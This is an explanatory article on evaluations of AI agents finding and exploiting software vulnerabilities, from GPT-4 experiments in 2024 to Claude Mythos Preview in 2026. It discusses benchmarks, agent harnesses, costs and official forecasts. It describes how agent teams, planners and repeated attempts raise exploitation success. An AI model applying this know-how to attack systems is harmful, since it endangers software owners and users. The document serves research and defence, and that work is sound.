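# Whether frontier AI models can find zero-day vulnerabilities on their own, and why discovery was once thought to be the defenders' margin

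## Zero-days, known flaws and the steps from a bug to an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make a program do what its owner did not allow, such as hand over private files or run a stranger's commands. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about, so no patch exists. Security researchers, criminals and intelligence agencies have hunted for zero-days for decades by reading code and running automated tools against it. Since 2024, researchers have also tested whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can find them. The early models could often attack a flaw that somebody had described to them but could rarely find one. This gap, the discovery margin, seemed to give defenders a margin of safety. Judging whether it did requires knowing what each test gave the model and what the testers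 accepted as success.

### The life of a flaw

In a hypothetical program for viewing photos, each photo file contains a caption, preceded by a number giving the caption's length. The programmer reserves room in memory for 100 characters, then has the program copy in as many characters as the number specifies, without checking that they fit. Ordinary photos cause no problems, but if the number is 5,000, the program writes far past the end of the reserved room, over other things it was keeping in memory.

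Any such mistake is a bug. This one is also a vulnerability, because people open photos that strangers send them. *Vulnerability*, a page from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the handling of such flaws, describes a vulnerability as a feature that lets an attacker do things "that wouldn't otherwise be available to them". A caption in the wrong typeface wouldn't do that, so it would only be a bug.

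The mistake sits in the program for nine years before a researcher reading the code notices that a check is missing. She could keep the knowledge to herself, sell it or use it, but she writes to the maintainer. This begins coordinated disclosure, in which the finder and the maintainer keep a flaw quiet until a fix is ready. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. The maintainer confirms the report, writes a patch that adds the missing check, and agrees a publication date with the researcher. According to CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, when they publish they will typically withhold the file that triggers the flaw, to slow down anyone who wants to build an attack from the announcement.

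On the agreed day the maintainer releases the new version, and the flaw gets an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, the public list that gives each disclosed vulnerability its own number. Authorised organisations, often the software's own supplier, assign the numbers, and under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) they should do so whether or not a fix exists. A flaw with a CVE number is therefore public, or soon will be, but may not have been repaired.

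The photo viewer now has a known flaw, also called a one-day or an N-day. Some users install the update that evening, some months later and some never. Meanwhile, an attacker can compare the old version with the new one, see the added check and work out what it is for. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a report by staff of the AI company Anthropic, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to known flaws on systems that don't yet have the fix.

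People use "zero-day" more loosely than this story suggests. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three meanings for "zero-day vulnerability": a flaw that neither the vendor nor the public knows about, a flaw that becomes public before the vendor hears of it, and a flaw that becomes public before a fix is available. Under the third meaning, the photo viewer could have a zero-day while its maintainer was writing the patch. Only the first and strictest meaning is suitable for judging whether a model can discover flaws, because a model may have read about a flaw that is already public.

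### Finding, reproducing and exploiting

Three tasks lie between a bug and an attack, and researchers have tested models on each.

| Task | Starting point | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The program, with no word that a flaw exists or where it lies | A real vulnerability, correctly identified |
| Reproduction | The program and a description of one flaw | An input that triggers that flaw |
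| Exploitation | A vulnerability, usually with a description or a triggering input | Control, access or another effect of use to an attacker |

In the photo viewer example, discovery means noticing that the program does not check the caption's length. Reproduction means using a description of that flaw to make a photo that crashes the viewer. The photo is a proof of concept, which shows that the flaw is real but does not give anyone control of the computer. Exploitation means making the overrun do something useful to an attacker, and modern operating systems have several defenses that make this harder.

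A person can manage one of these steps and fail at the next. A reader can be right about the missing check and still not produce the photo, if the program reads captions only after a dozen other conditions hold. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark built mainly on reproduction, cites an estimate that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report.

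The step to exploitation is often harder still. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, withheld the descriptions of 15 flaws from OpenAI's model GPT-4. It picked out the right flaw in a third of the cases and managed to exploit just one. Two years later the same gap showed up in much harder software. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, that an attacker could trigger over a network, but Carlini and colleagues report that after several thousand scans it had exploited none of these, because of the kernel's layered defences. (It did better with flaws open to someone who already had an account on the machine.)

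Models also often reproduce a flaw without managing to exploit it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Every model tested could trigger the flaws it was given, but only Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and later models made any progress towards exploiting them.

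A model can also exploit a flaw it would never have found, and the idea that discovery was the defenders' margin relied on this difference. A high score on exploitation is therefore poor evidence of how well a model finds flaws. The research group Epoch AI makes this point in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), noting that the roughly fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks it gathered mostly measure how well a model builds exploits.

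### What a machine can confirm

Long before language models, defenders automated part of the search for vulnerabilities with fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Wang and colleagues report that OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, has found over 13,000 vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 projects since 2016.

Fuzzing works best together with sanitizers. A sanitizer is a set of checks that the compiler inserts into a test version of the program, around operations that touch memory. When the photo viewer tries to write the 101st character of a caption, the check stops the program and prints a report. Without the check, the viewer might keep running with slightly damaged memory, and nobody would notice.

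Fuzzers miss flaws that need an unlikely combination of circumstances. Random bytes seldom form a valid photo, let alone one whose only error is a false caption length. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, also at Anthropic, described a flaw in a library for GIF images that tests could have missed even if they had run every line and branch of the code, because only a very specific sequence of operations triggers it. Their model found the flaw by working out how the compression method behaves.

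A sanitizer can confirm a memory error no matter who or what found it, which is why so much of the evidence about language models concerns such errors. For reproducing known flaws, Wang and colleagues use an even stricter check, requiring that the input crash the unpatched version but not the patched one. A newly discovered flaw has no patch yet, but the sanitizer still separates real errors from imagined ones. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and all 112 were real. A sanitizer does not measure how serious an error is, though, and many crashes are of no use to an attacker.

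Flaws of logic or permission may not cause a crash. Suppose the photo viewer gains a website where people keep albums, and the programmer forgets to check that whoever deletes an album also owns it. The deletion runs without error, and a tool can't detect the breach unless it has the rule about ownership. In a real case, a missing permission check in a WordPress plugin for online courses let strangers change or delete data. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can exploit 40 known flaws in web applications, including this one. A program could grade the attempts because the researchers had fixed eight harmful outcomes in advance for it to check, such as an altered database or an administrator's login.

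An open-ended search has no such list, so somebody has to read the reports. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, searched a web-service codebase with 24 set-ups of models and tools. They had each model re-examine its own findings, then added an independent review of the source code, and finally tried to prove each flaw in isolation. These checks take the place of a single crash report and still leave some doubt. A count of memory errors confirmed by a sanitizer therefore deserves more trust than an equally long list of logic flaws.

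### Agents and repeated attempts

A language model by itself only produces text. Nearly all the tests discussed here concern agents, which are models working in a loop with tools such as a terminal or a web browser. The model takes an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. The software that runs the loop and supplies the tools and instructions is called the harness, or scaffold. It can be very small; Fang and colleagues wrote theirs in 91 lines of code.

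An agent can behave differently each time it attempts a task, so testers usually run each task several times. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts, and it can be much higher than the success rate for single attempts. Given descriptions of the flaws, the GPT-4 agent of Fang and colleagues succeeded in 40.0% of single attempts but reached a pass@5 of 86.7%.

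If every attempt on every task had the same independent chance p of success, pass@k would equal 1 − (1 − p)^k, or about 92% for p = 0.4 and k = 5. The measured figure is a little lower because an agent solves some tasks nearly every time and never solves others, however many attempts it gets. The gap can be large. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) reports 18% for single attempts and 42% for pass@5, where the formula would give 63%.

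They treat pass@5 as their main measure because an attacker needs to succeed only once. This seems right for exploitation, since the attacker can see which attempt worked. It applies less well to discovery, where five searches may yield one true report and many false ones, which a person must sort unless a sanitizer can. Repeated searches also find different flaws, which a yes-or-no score per task does not capture. In the study by Galea Curmi and Wilde, an average run recovered between 68% and 91% of the security flaws that two runs of the same model found in total.

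### Two meanings of "zero-day" in tests of models

The 2024 paper by Zhu and colleagues has "zero-day" in its title, but its 14 test flaws all had CVE numbers, with publication dates between February and May 2024. They counted as zero-days in the experiment because the agents received no description of them. *CVE-Bench*, also by Zhu and colleagues, uses the term the same way. The agent gets only the task in the "zero-day setting" and also gets the published description in the "one-day setting". OpenAI runs a version of that benchmark too, in what Epoch AI lists as a "0-day" configuration.

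In this usage, the flaw is at most new to the model. A success is weaker evidence of discovery than finding a flaw nobody knew about, partly because the agent may be recalling the flaw from CVE entries, advisories or patches in its training data. Choosing flaws published after the model's training data ends, as Zhu and colleagues did in 2024, largely solves this problem, but the precaution no longer works once someone runs the test on a newer model.

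How much models benefit from remembering published flaws is uncertain. In *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write programs that scan code for flaws, Claude Opus 4.8 could name the exact CVE in 10% of 100 sampled tasks and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 8%. Disguising the names in the code cut both figures to 1% but reduced the share of tasks solved by only three and two percentage points, respectively. This is a reason not to dismiss results on published flaws, but memory remains a concern because writing a scanner is a different task from finding a flaw.

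Selection worries me less obviously but matters as much.

Zhu and colleagues included in their 2024 set only flaws that they had exploited by hand, so an agent in such a test always faces a program with a flaw that can be exploited in the set-up provided. Someone searching for a true zero-day may be examining a program with nothing worth finding, and the effort of a real search has to include the work spent on all the programs where no flaw is found.

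Tests on withheld flaws can also understate what a model does, because it usually gets credit only for the listed flaw. Zhu and colleagues describe one run in which an agent broke into a website through a different flaw. Wang and colleagues asked agents to reproduce particular known flaws, and the agents sometimes triggered different ones, ten of which were previously unknown.

Testing a model on previously unknown flaws removes most of these doubts, because there is no description of the flaw for the model to have read. Carlini and colleagues give this reason for moving from benchmarks to searches in current software. The model may still have seen the source code, or a similar mistake in another program, as Galea Curmi and Wilde concede about their own study. But human researchers also look for variants of old mistakes, and they still get credit for the flaws they find.

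### What "autonomously" can mean

Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview found and exploited a flaw "fully autonomously", meaning that no human took part in either step after the initial request. People still chose the software, set up an isolated computer for the agent and wrote the request. Afterwards, professional reviewers checked the most serious findings before anyone sent them to maintainers.

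People do more in other work described as autonomous. Zhu and colleagues collected background documents on each type of flaw by hand for their 2024 agents, supplied details such as a user account where the attack needed one, and read the records of each run to decide whether it had succeeded. For some browser flaws, Mythos Preview built a first exploit alone, and Anthropic's staff then worked with it to make the attack more severe.

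Telling an agent where to look weakens a claim that it discovered a flaw on its own more than any other kind of help. If a person names only the program, the agent has perhaps millions of lines to search. If the person names the faulty function, the agent has only a page to search and has nearly been told the answer. Choosing targets and checking results afterwards weakens the claim less, and an attacker could do both.

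## 2024: GPT-4 exploits flaws described to it and mostly fails without the description

A small experiment at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign supplied the figures behind the belief that language models could exploit flaws but not find them. In April 2024 Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 15 known flaws, first with their published descriptions and then without. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 with the descriptions, a pass@5 of 87%, and only one, or 7%, without them.

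### Fifteen flaws, ten models and two scanners

Fourteen of the flaws came from the CVE catalogue and one from an academic paper. Most were in web applications, including WordPress plugins and a ticket reservation system. The rest included one in a Python package and one in a tool for running containers, which are sealed-off compartments for software. Eight were rated high or critical in severity. Fang and colleagues used only open-source software, because they had to rebuild each vulnerable version on an isolated machine, and they dropped any flaw they couldn't reproduce. This selection probably made the set easier than a random sample from the catalogue.

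The researchers ran the same simple agent with ten models: GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models such as Llama 2 and Mixtral. They didn't test any models from Anthropic or Google. The agent could use a browser, a terminal and web search, and the researchers judged by hand whether each attack had worked. Every model except GPT-4 scored zero, so the researchers cautiously suggested that GPT-4 had an "emergent capability". They also mentioned that the other models were much worse at operating the tools, which could have made them fail even if they understood the flaws.

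Two widely used security tools, ZAP and Metasploit, also scored zero. I wouldn't make much of this.

Several of the flaws were in software that these two tools can't examine, so the researchers didn't run the tools on that software. The researchers also say that neither tool can carry out an attack unaided.

GPT-4 failed to exploit two of the flaws described to it. It could not navigate one application, whose menus depended heavily on JavaScript. The detailed description of the other flaw was in Chinese, which may have confused the agent because its instructions were in English.

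An attempt cost $3.52 on average, nearly all of it for text the model had to read, since web pages and terminal logs are long. At a 40% success rate per attempt, that comes to $8.80 per exploit. Fang and colleagues compare this with $25 for a human expert, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour. They didn't time any experts, and the $8.80 leaves out their labour in setting up targets and checking results. Still, GPT-4's main advantage for an attacker was its price. In Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* (2024), Daniel Kang, one of the four researchers, said it did nothing an expert human couldn't do.

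Exploiting a flaw cost much more without a description. Fang and colleagues don't report the cost of these attempts, but each probably cost about as much as an attempt with a description, because the agent took nearly as many actions. At that rate, five attempts on each of 15 flaws would have cost about $260, and they produced an exploit for one flaw.

Finding a vulnerability should take more actions than exploiting a known one, but the agent averaged 21.3 actions without the description and 24.3 with it. The researchers suspected that it was running out of room in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. They also saw it list several kinds of attack that might work, pick one, try variations on it and never return to the list. They concluded that their agent was "much more capable of exploiting vulnerabilities than finding vulnerabilities". Others soon took the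 7% success rate without the description as a sign that defenders had time.

### What the description was worth

When the researchers removed only the description, the number of flaws GPT-4 exploited fell from 13 to one. This drop doesn't measure discovery alone, because it also includes flaws that GPT-4 found but failed to exploit. Fang and colleagues counted the two steps separately and found that, without the description, GPT-4 identified 5 of the 15 flaws and exploited 1 of those 5.

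With descriptions, GPT-4 had failed on only two flaws in the whole set. Even if both were among the five it identified without descriptions, it had exploited the other three when they were described. So there were at least two flaws that GPT-4 correctly identified on its own but could exploit only with a description.

One likely reason is that a description contains more than the name of a flaw. Zhu and colleagues, who reused this agent in their own study, report that it also received the vulnerable endpoints, the addresses in the application where the flaw could be reached. An agent that identifies the type of flaw on its own may lack such details.

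The other possible reason is that an agent without a description may get fewer informed attempts. An agent with a description knows about the flaw in all five attempts, while an agent without one might identify the right flaw in only one, and so get one chance to exploit it. If GPT-4 had one informed attempt at each of the five flaws, and succeeded 40% of the time as it did with descriptions, it would exploit two on average, and about a third of the time it would exploit one or none. So a single success isn't surprising even if the description's details didn't help with exploitation. Fang and colleagues don't report in how many attempts GPT-4 identified each flaw, so we can't tell the two explanations apart. Under either explanation, the description improved the agent's chances of exploiting the flaws as well as finding them.

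Without the descriptions, GPT-4's success rate fell thirteenfold, and how much of that was due to discovery depends on how one counts. GPT-4 identified only a third of the flaws, which accounts for a factor of 3, and it exploited 20% of the flaws it knew about instead of 87%, which accounts for a factor of 4.3. By this measure, weaker exploitation contributed more to the fall than failed discovery. But of the 13 flaws that GPT-4 could exploit with a description, it failed to identify between eight and ten without one, so in most cases it never got as far as trying to exploit the right flaw.

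The 33% figure is the relevant one for discovery. It is well below the 87% for exploiting described flaws, so it still supports the researchers' conclusion, though much less dramatically than the 7% does. It may also be slightly too high, because the researchers don't define what counted as identifying a flaw, and an agent that tries the common types of attack will sometimes name the right one by luck.

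All of these numbers are also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is under 1% to about 32% for one success in 15 runs, about 12% to 62% for five in 15, and under 1% to about 72% for one in five.

Fang and colleagues also write that GPT-4 identified 55.6% of the 11 flaws published after its training data ended, but no whole number out of 11 gives that percentage (six would be 54.5%). Five out of nine does, and GPT-4 exploited nine of the later flaws when given descriptions, so they may have used those nine as the base. If so, GPT-4 could exploit all five of the flaws it identified when it had descriptions, but only one of them without. It would also have identified none of the four older flaws, the only ones it could have remembered from training.

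### Whether GPT-4 looked up the exploits

The security researcher Chris Rohlf disputed the April result in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. Exploits for some of the 15 flaws were already public, and Rohlf objected that an agent with web search might have found one and run it, which takes much less skill than working out an attack from a description. Koshy (2024), in *Excellent piece by Chris Rohlf*, recommended Rohlf's piece to the security mailing list Dailydave eleven days after the date on the study.

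In Fang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 exploited nine of the 11 flaws published after its training data ended, or 82%, so it can't have been relying on memory alone. It could still have found exploits by searching the web, because a flaw published in February 2024 was online by the time of the experiment. That is less likely for the four flaws published in mid-March, less than a month before the study came out, because there had been little time for anyone to post an exploit.

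Two other facts suggest that GPT-4 did more than copy. GPT-3.5 and the open-weight models had the same access to search and still exploited none of the flaws, so even if the answers were online, using them took some ability. And at least one attack, on an online shop, required the agent to write a program based on what it had just seen on that site.

I think the objection is right about what the 87% measures, but it matters less for judging the danger, since real attackers can use search engines too. The objection is hard to examine further because the researchers withheld their prompts at OpenAI's request and don't report which successful runs drew on a public exploit.

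Web search could also have affected the runs without the CVE description, which bear more directly on discovery. Fang and colleagues describe no other change to the setup. If the agent could still search, it could have looked up the software by name and read about its known flaws. It might then have found some of the five flaws it identified by looking them up.

Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology, quoted by Gregory (2024) on an IBM blog, wondered whether the agent had really worked without human intervention. He also pointed out that "one-day" can cover anything from a near copy of an old flaw to something quite new. Five of the 15 resembled old flaws, at least in type. They were cases of cross-site scripting, in which a site lets an attacker's code run in other visitors' browsers, a standard type of web flaw for decades.

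### Teams of agents

Fang and colleagues had suggested that an agent that got stuck on one idea might do better with a planner and helpers. In June 2024 Zhu and colleagues, including all four members of the earlier group, reported on such a system, called HPTSA (hierarchical planning and task-specific agents). A planning agent explores a website and decides what to try and on which pages. A manager then chooses among six other agents, most of them specialists in one type of web attack, and uses what each reports to instruct the next. When one specialist fails, another starts afresh, so no agent has to abandon its own approach.

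The June version reported results on 15 flaws, with a pass@5 of 53% and an improvement of up to 4.5 times over earlier agents. However, its tables listed only 14 flaws, and it gave the success rate for single attempts as 33.3% in one place and 18% in another. The version that Zhu and colleagues published at a conference in March 2026 covers 14 flaws and reports a pass@5 of 42%, a success rate of 18% for single attempts, and an improvement of up to 4.3 times. The later figures are more reliable, but press reports from 2024 use the earlier, higher ones.

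The 4.3 compares the team with the April agent, without descriptions, on single attempts. On pass@5 the team did only twice as well. Zhu and colleagues also ran the April agent with descriptions, and its pass@5 was 1.8 times the team's. From these ratios one can work out roughly how the April agent did on the new flaws:

| GPT-4 set-up | Pass@5 on the April flaws (15) | Pass@5 on the team study's flaws (14) |
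|---|---|---|
| Single agent with description | 87% | about 76% |
| Single agent without description | 7% | about 21% |
| Team without description | not tested | 42% |

Without descriptions, the same design of agent did about three times as well on the second set of flaws as on the first (middle row). The difference was only between one flaw and three, so it could easily be chance. Or the second set may have been easier to search, since it contained only web flaws with a clear trigger. Either way, the 7% success rate on the first set was a poor guide to how GPT-4 would do on other flaws. The description multiplied the single agent's success by 13 on the first set, in April, but by less than 4 on the second.

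Four flaws appear in both studies. One is in flusity-CMS, a program for managing websites. Without a description, Fang and colleagues' agent had settled on the wrong type of attack and stuck with it. The team exploited the flaw because, after two other specialists had finished, the manager sent one that dealt with the right type. Another flaw is in alf.io, the ticket reservation system. GPT-4 had exploited it in April with a description, but the team never did, because the attack depends on an address that no page of the site mentions, and better planning could not make up for that missing information. Reading alf.io's open-source code might have revealed the address, but these agents were exploring running websites from the outside.

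Zhu and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them. Removing the specialists' background documents cut pass@5 by a fifth. Sending in specialists at random, instead of letting the planner and manager choose them, cut it sixfold, to about one flaw in 14. Much of GPT-4's weakness at discovery in April therefore seems to have come from how its agent organised the search. Replacing GPT-4 with o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length, brought no improvement. Perhaps a structure designed to make up for GPT-4's habits did little to help a model with different habits, though the researchers don't establish the cause.

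The team also cost more to run, at $4.39 per attempt and $24.40 per success. Each success cost about 2.8 times as much as in April, when the agent was given a description of the flaw. The researchers estimated that a human expert would cost $75, again based on an assumed working time.

This time the researchers checked by hand that the agents had not searched the web for the flaws, which removes the main objection to the April study. The agents still had some help, since an agent given a user account may take it as a hint to look at the pages behind the login. Nine of the 14 flaws also belonged to a type for which the agents' team had a specialist. That seems fair to me, as these types are among the most common on the web and any attacker would prepare for them.

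Theuse of "zero-day vulnerabilities" in the study's title overstated this result. In *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, a short post from that June, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2024) objected: "The LLMs aren't finding new vulnerabilities." He took the flaws to be new only to the models. His wording understates what the agents did, since they had to search for the flaws without being told where they were. But the study couldn't show whether the agents would notice anything that people had missed. Schneier asked his readers to imagine such a system combined with a second AI that found new flaws in code, and by 2026 one model could do both jobs.

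Kang drew a bolder conclusion from the same results. In IT Brew's *Teams of GPT-4 agents prove adept at autonomously exploiting zero days*, he said the leading AI companies had all tested their models before release and wrongly described them as no better than automatic scanners at finding vulnerabilities. His own comparison gives him some support, since the scanners found none of the flaws on which the team of agents reached 42%. He thought tests of a chatbot would miss this ability because a chatbot can't open the website it is supposed to attack and depends on a person to describe it.

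## Why discovery was taken to be the defenders' margin

Kang's warning contrasted with the relief that had followed his group's first experiment. Fang and colleagues themselves called it fortunate that GPT-4 needed the descriptions. In Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT can craft attacks based on chip vulnerabilities*, a journalist wrote that "luckily for humanity" the model could attack only known flaws. (The flaws were in software, whatever the headline says about chips.) The relief makes sense to anyone who accepts five claims:

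1. Installing a patch stops attacks on a known flaw.
2. A zero-day has no patch, so the ability to find one is more dangerous than the ability to exploit a known flaw.
3. Discovery is scarce, because the searcher has a great deal of code to read, no hint of where to look and no sign of getting closer.
4. Language models recombine what people have published, so they can attack a flaw that somebody has described but can't find a new one.
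5. This limit will last, or tests will show it giving way early enough for defenders to prepare.

This argument is a reconstruction. Researchers, officials and AI companies stated parts of it, usually more cautiously, but none of those quoted here defended all five claims, and some rejected one or two.

### Patches, and machines that don't have them

*Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a forecast the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in May 2025, explains the role of patches most clearly. Attacks on known flaws, it says, depend on finding systems that nobody has updated, whereas an attacker with a zero-day can expect the target to be vulnerable. The forecast does not rank discovery above exploitation. OpenAI's risk framework comes closer to doing so. According to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach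 the framework's highest level, Critical, by finding and exploiting zero-days in many well-defended systems without human help.

A patch protects only the machines that have it, though. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) uses older measurements of how quickly people install patches, in which only about half of machines had protection against half of the flaws after 100 days. Some organisations can't tolerate the downtime, and others fear that an update will break something they depend on. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the first in a series for governments by an expert panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also notes that patching takes so much labour and time that attackers can still break into systems that nobody has fixed yet.

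Publishing a patch also helps attackers, because it reveals the flaw. In the data Lohn and Jackson used, about half of the flaws had a working exploit within 50 days. A model good at exploiting known flaws would shorten that delay. Lohn and Jackson estimated that if writing exploits took no time, 60% more computers would be exposed on day 100, at least for flaws where defenders had no head start. If writing patches also took no time, the increase would still be 30%, because people would install the patches as slowly as before.

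GPT-4's success with described flaws was therefore bad news for anyone who patches slowly, whether or not the model could discover flaws itself. The claim about patches holds for an organisation that installs them within days, but that organisation can do much less about a flaw with no patch. It therefore had the most to gain from the models' weakness at discovery.

The NCSC made a similar distinction between attackers. It forecast that by 2027 AI would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws. It rated help with zero-days as "highly likely", one step lower on its scale, and only for skilled groups that could adapt a model or build their own. On this view, defenders had a margin because most attackers would still be limited to known flaws. But nine months after the forecast, Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model sold to the public, was finding real flaws in Firefox.

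Discovery is also useful to maintainers, who need it to fix flaws before anyone attacks, and calling it the more dangerous skill leaves this out. An October 2025 update to the expert panel's work, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), weighs this benefit against defenders' old disadvantage of having to find and patch every serious flaw when an attacker may need only one. It calls the balance unclear.

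### Searching without a hint

Fang and colleagues concluded from their experiment that "uncovering a vulnerability is more difficult than exploiting it". In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, the NCSC had similarly expected vulnerability research to keep relying on human expertise in the near term. It expected AI to make existing techniques more efficient, mainly for groups that were already capable.

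*Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, attributes the continuing abundance of serious flaws to a shortage of people to look for them. It argues that there is so much software that attackers and defenders have each been sampling only a small part of it.

The origin of the argument about having no sign of progress is less certain. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) cites missing guidance and feedback as a reason some tasks have resisted automation, but it is referring to break-ins to live networks, where one wrong character can ruin an attempt. It treats searching source code as easier for a model, because the model can read the program it is examining. Anyone who wanted to use the lack of feedback as an argument about discovery therefore had to adapt it from an argument about network break-ins.

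Software can also handle a large search more easily than people can. Fang and colleagues point out that agents, unlike experts, are trivial to scale up. Suppose one attempt has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw. If attempts were independent, 300 of them would have about a 95% chance of finding it (1 − 0.99^300). At the April 2024 cost of $3.52 per attempt, they would cost about $1,060. If the flaw were a memory error, a sanitizer could identify the successful attempts without anyone reading the rest.

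This is optimistic because real attempts are not independent. For a flaw in logic or permissions, somebody would also have to read all 300 reports. The claim that discovery is scarce was therefore weakest for memory errors and stronger for web applications. Even there, paying for more attempts was quicker than hiring more experts.

No forecast or system card discussed here contains the claim that language models can't discover flaws because they only recombine published descriptions. The closest is the NCSC's view in January 2024 that AI could produce malware that evades security filters, but only after training on good examples of exploits. That is a much narrower claim than a general inability to find flaws. The recombination claim would still explain the April result, since the model had less to recombine without a description.

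This explanation is weak because finding a vulnerability seldom requires a new kind of idea. The missing length check in the photo viewer was unknown because nobody had looked at that line carefully, and programmers have been making the same mistake for decades. A model trained on public code has seen many examples of it, often next to the fix, so the training that was supposed to rule out discovery may have made it possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits large training datasets with making models particularly good at finding flaws in publicly available code.

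A model may score well on old flaws because it remembers the published answers, a problem the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also warns about. This justifies doubts about particular scores, but a model with an inflated score could still be able to find new flaws.

Weak results may also have come from limited tools. In March 2023 OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4, describing the model's abilities and risks. Outside security experts had found that GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code fit in its context window. Most real programs were far too large, but later models could take in much more. GPT-4 also performed better with a better harness in the team study of June 2024.

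Testing methods also pushed scores down. According to the January 2025 report, benchmarks usually count a near miss as a failure, even though a person with moderate experience might easily finish the task. The 2026 edition adds that outside groups have reportedly built better harnesses and drawn more ability out of some models than pre-release testing had found. A low score showed that one set-up had failed within one budget, and treating it as the model's limit meant assuming that nobody would build a better set-up or spend more.

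### What the forecasters expected

In its January 2024 assessment, the NCSC expected the gap to last over the next two years, assuming no major breakthrough in AI. The agency said this assumption needed regular review because a breakthrough could have significant implications for the development of zero-day exploits.

The AI companies relied more on noticing the change early enough. OpenAI tests its models against levels of risk and adds safeguards as they reach each level. OpenAI's 2025 *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reported that neither model reached High, the level below Critical, for cybersecurity. The table shows how official and company judgements changed.

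| Date | Source | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | NCSC | Vulnerability research will keep relying on human expertise in the near term |
| May 2024 | *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* | No substantial evidence that AI can automate sophisticated tasks that would tip the balance towards attackers |
| January 2025 | *International AI Safety Report* | Significant progress in finding flaws, but traditional methods still dominate |
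| April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini are below the High level |
| May 2025 | NCSC | AI is highly likely to improve zero-day discovery for skilled groups by 2027 |
| February 2026 | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Models are particularly skilled at discovering flaws, but long attacks remain unreliable |

In 21 months, the expert panel thus went from finding no substantial evidence of a threat to the balance to calling models particularly skilled at discovery. The evidence for its first change of view, in January 2025, included a chart showing that OpenAI's o1 detected 79% of vulnerabilities in a test based on a US government contest, against 21% for GPT-4o, a model four months older. But the 2026 edition describes a benchmark by the same lead researcher, Ristea, as a test of exploitation, so the 79% may be weak evidence of skill at discovery.

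The January 2025 report also credits teams of agents with finding "previously unknown" flaws. This description fits the HPTSA study, although the flaws in that study all had CVE numbers. If that is the study meant, the loose use of "zero-day" in its title had carried over into advice to governments. The report had a better example, a previously unknown flaw that a Google system had found in the database software SQLite.

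Tests made for other purposes gave poor warning that models might be able to discover vulnerabilities. Many were capture-the-flag exercises, security puzzles in which someone has planted a flaw for the player to find and exploit. According to the January 2025 report, models without guidance solved none of the puzzles in one set that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. Ordinary software isn't guaranteed to contain a flaw, but it offers far more targets, and a searcher can take whichever flaw turns up, so models could have been closer to discovering vulnerabilities than this result suggested.

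By 2025 officials had largely stopped claiming that the gap would last. The January report said rapid progress made it hard to rule out large-scale risks in the near term, and in May the NCSC said that "technical surprise is likely". OpenAI's tests eventually gave a warning. In March 2026 the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) announced OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. Five months later the company could not rule out Critical capability in another model, which left defenders little time to use the warning.

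### The case that exploitation is the harder step

Evidence that exploitation is harder than discovery predates the April 2024 experiment. The experts who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in 2023 found that it performed poorly at building exploits for the vulnerabilities they had identified. According to the system card, it was also poor at finding new vulnerabilities, so the tests did not support the idea that models could exploit flaws before they could find them. A year later, in Fang and colleagues' runs without vulnerability descriptions, GPT-4 again failed to exploit most of the flaws it identified.

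Human experts also need time to write exploits. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart in which turning a vulnerability into an exploit took about three weeks on average. The 2025 paper concludes that the work takes a lot of skill and few people can do it. If so, exploit writers are scarce, as flaw finders are, and automating exploit writing removes a different protection from the one removed by automating discovery.

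In its January 2025 report, the international panel called real intrusions "inherently more complex" than autonomous discovery. A year later it still found that agents could not reliably carry out long attacks, because they ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. These judgements concern whole attacks, which include choosing a target and moving through its network after the first break-in. They show that finding a flaw is far from enough to carry out an attack, but not that exploiting a single flaw is harder than finding it.

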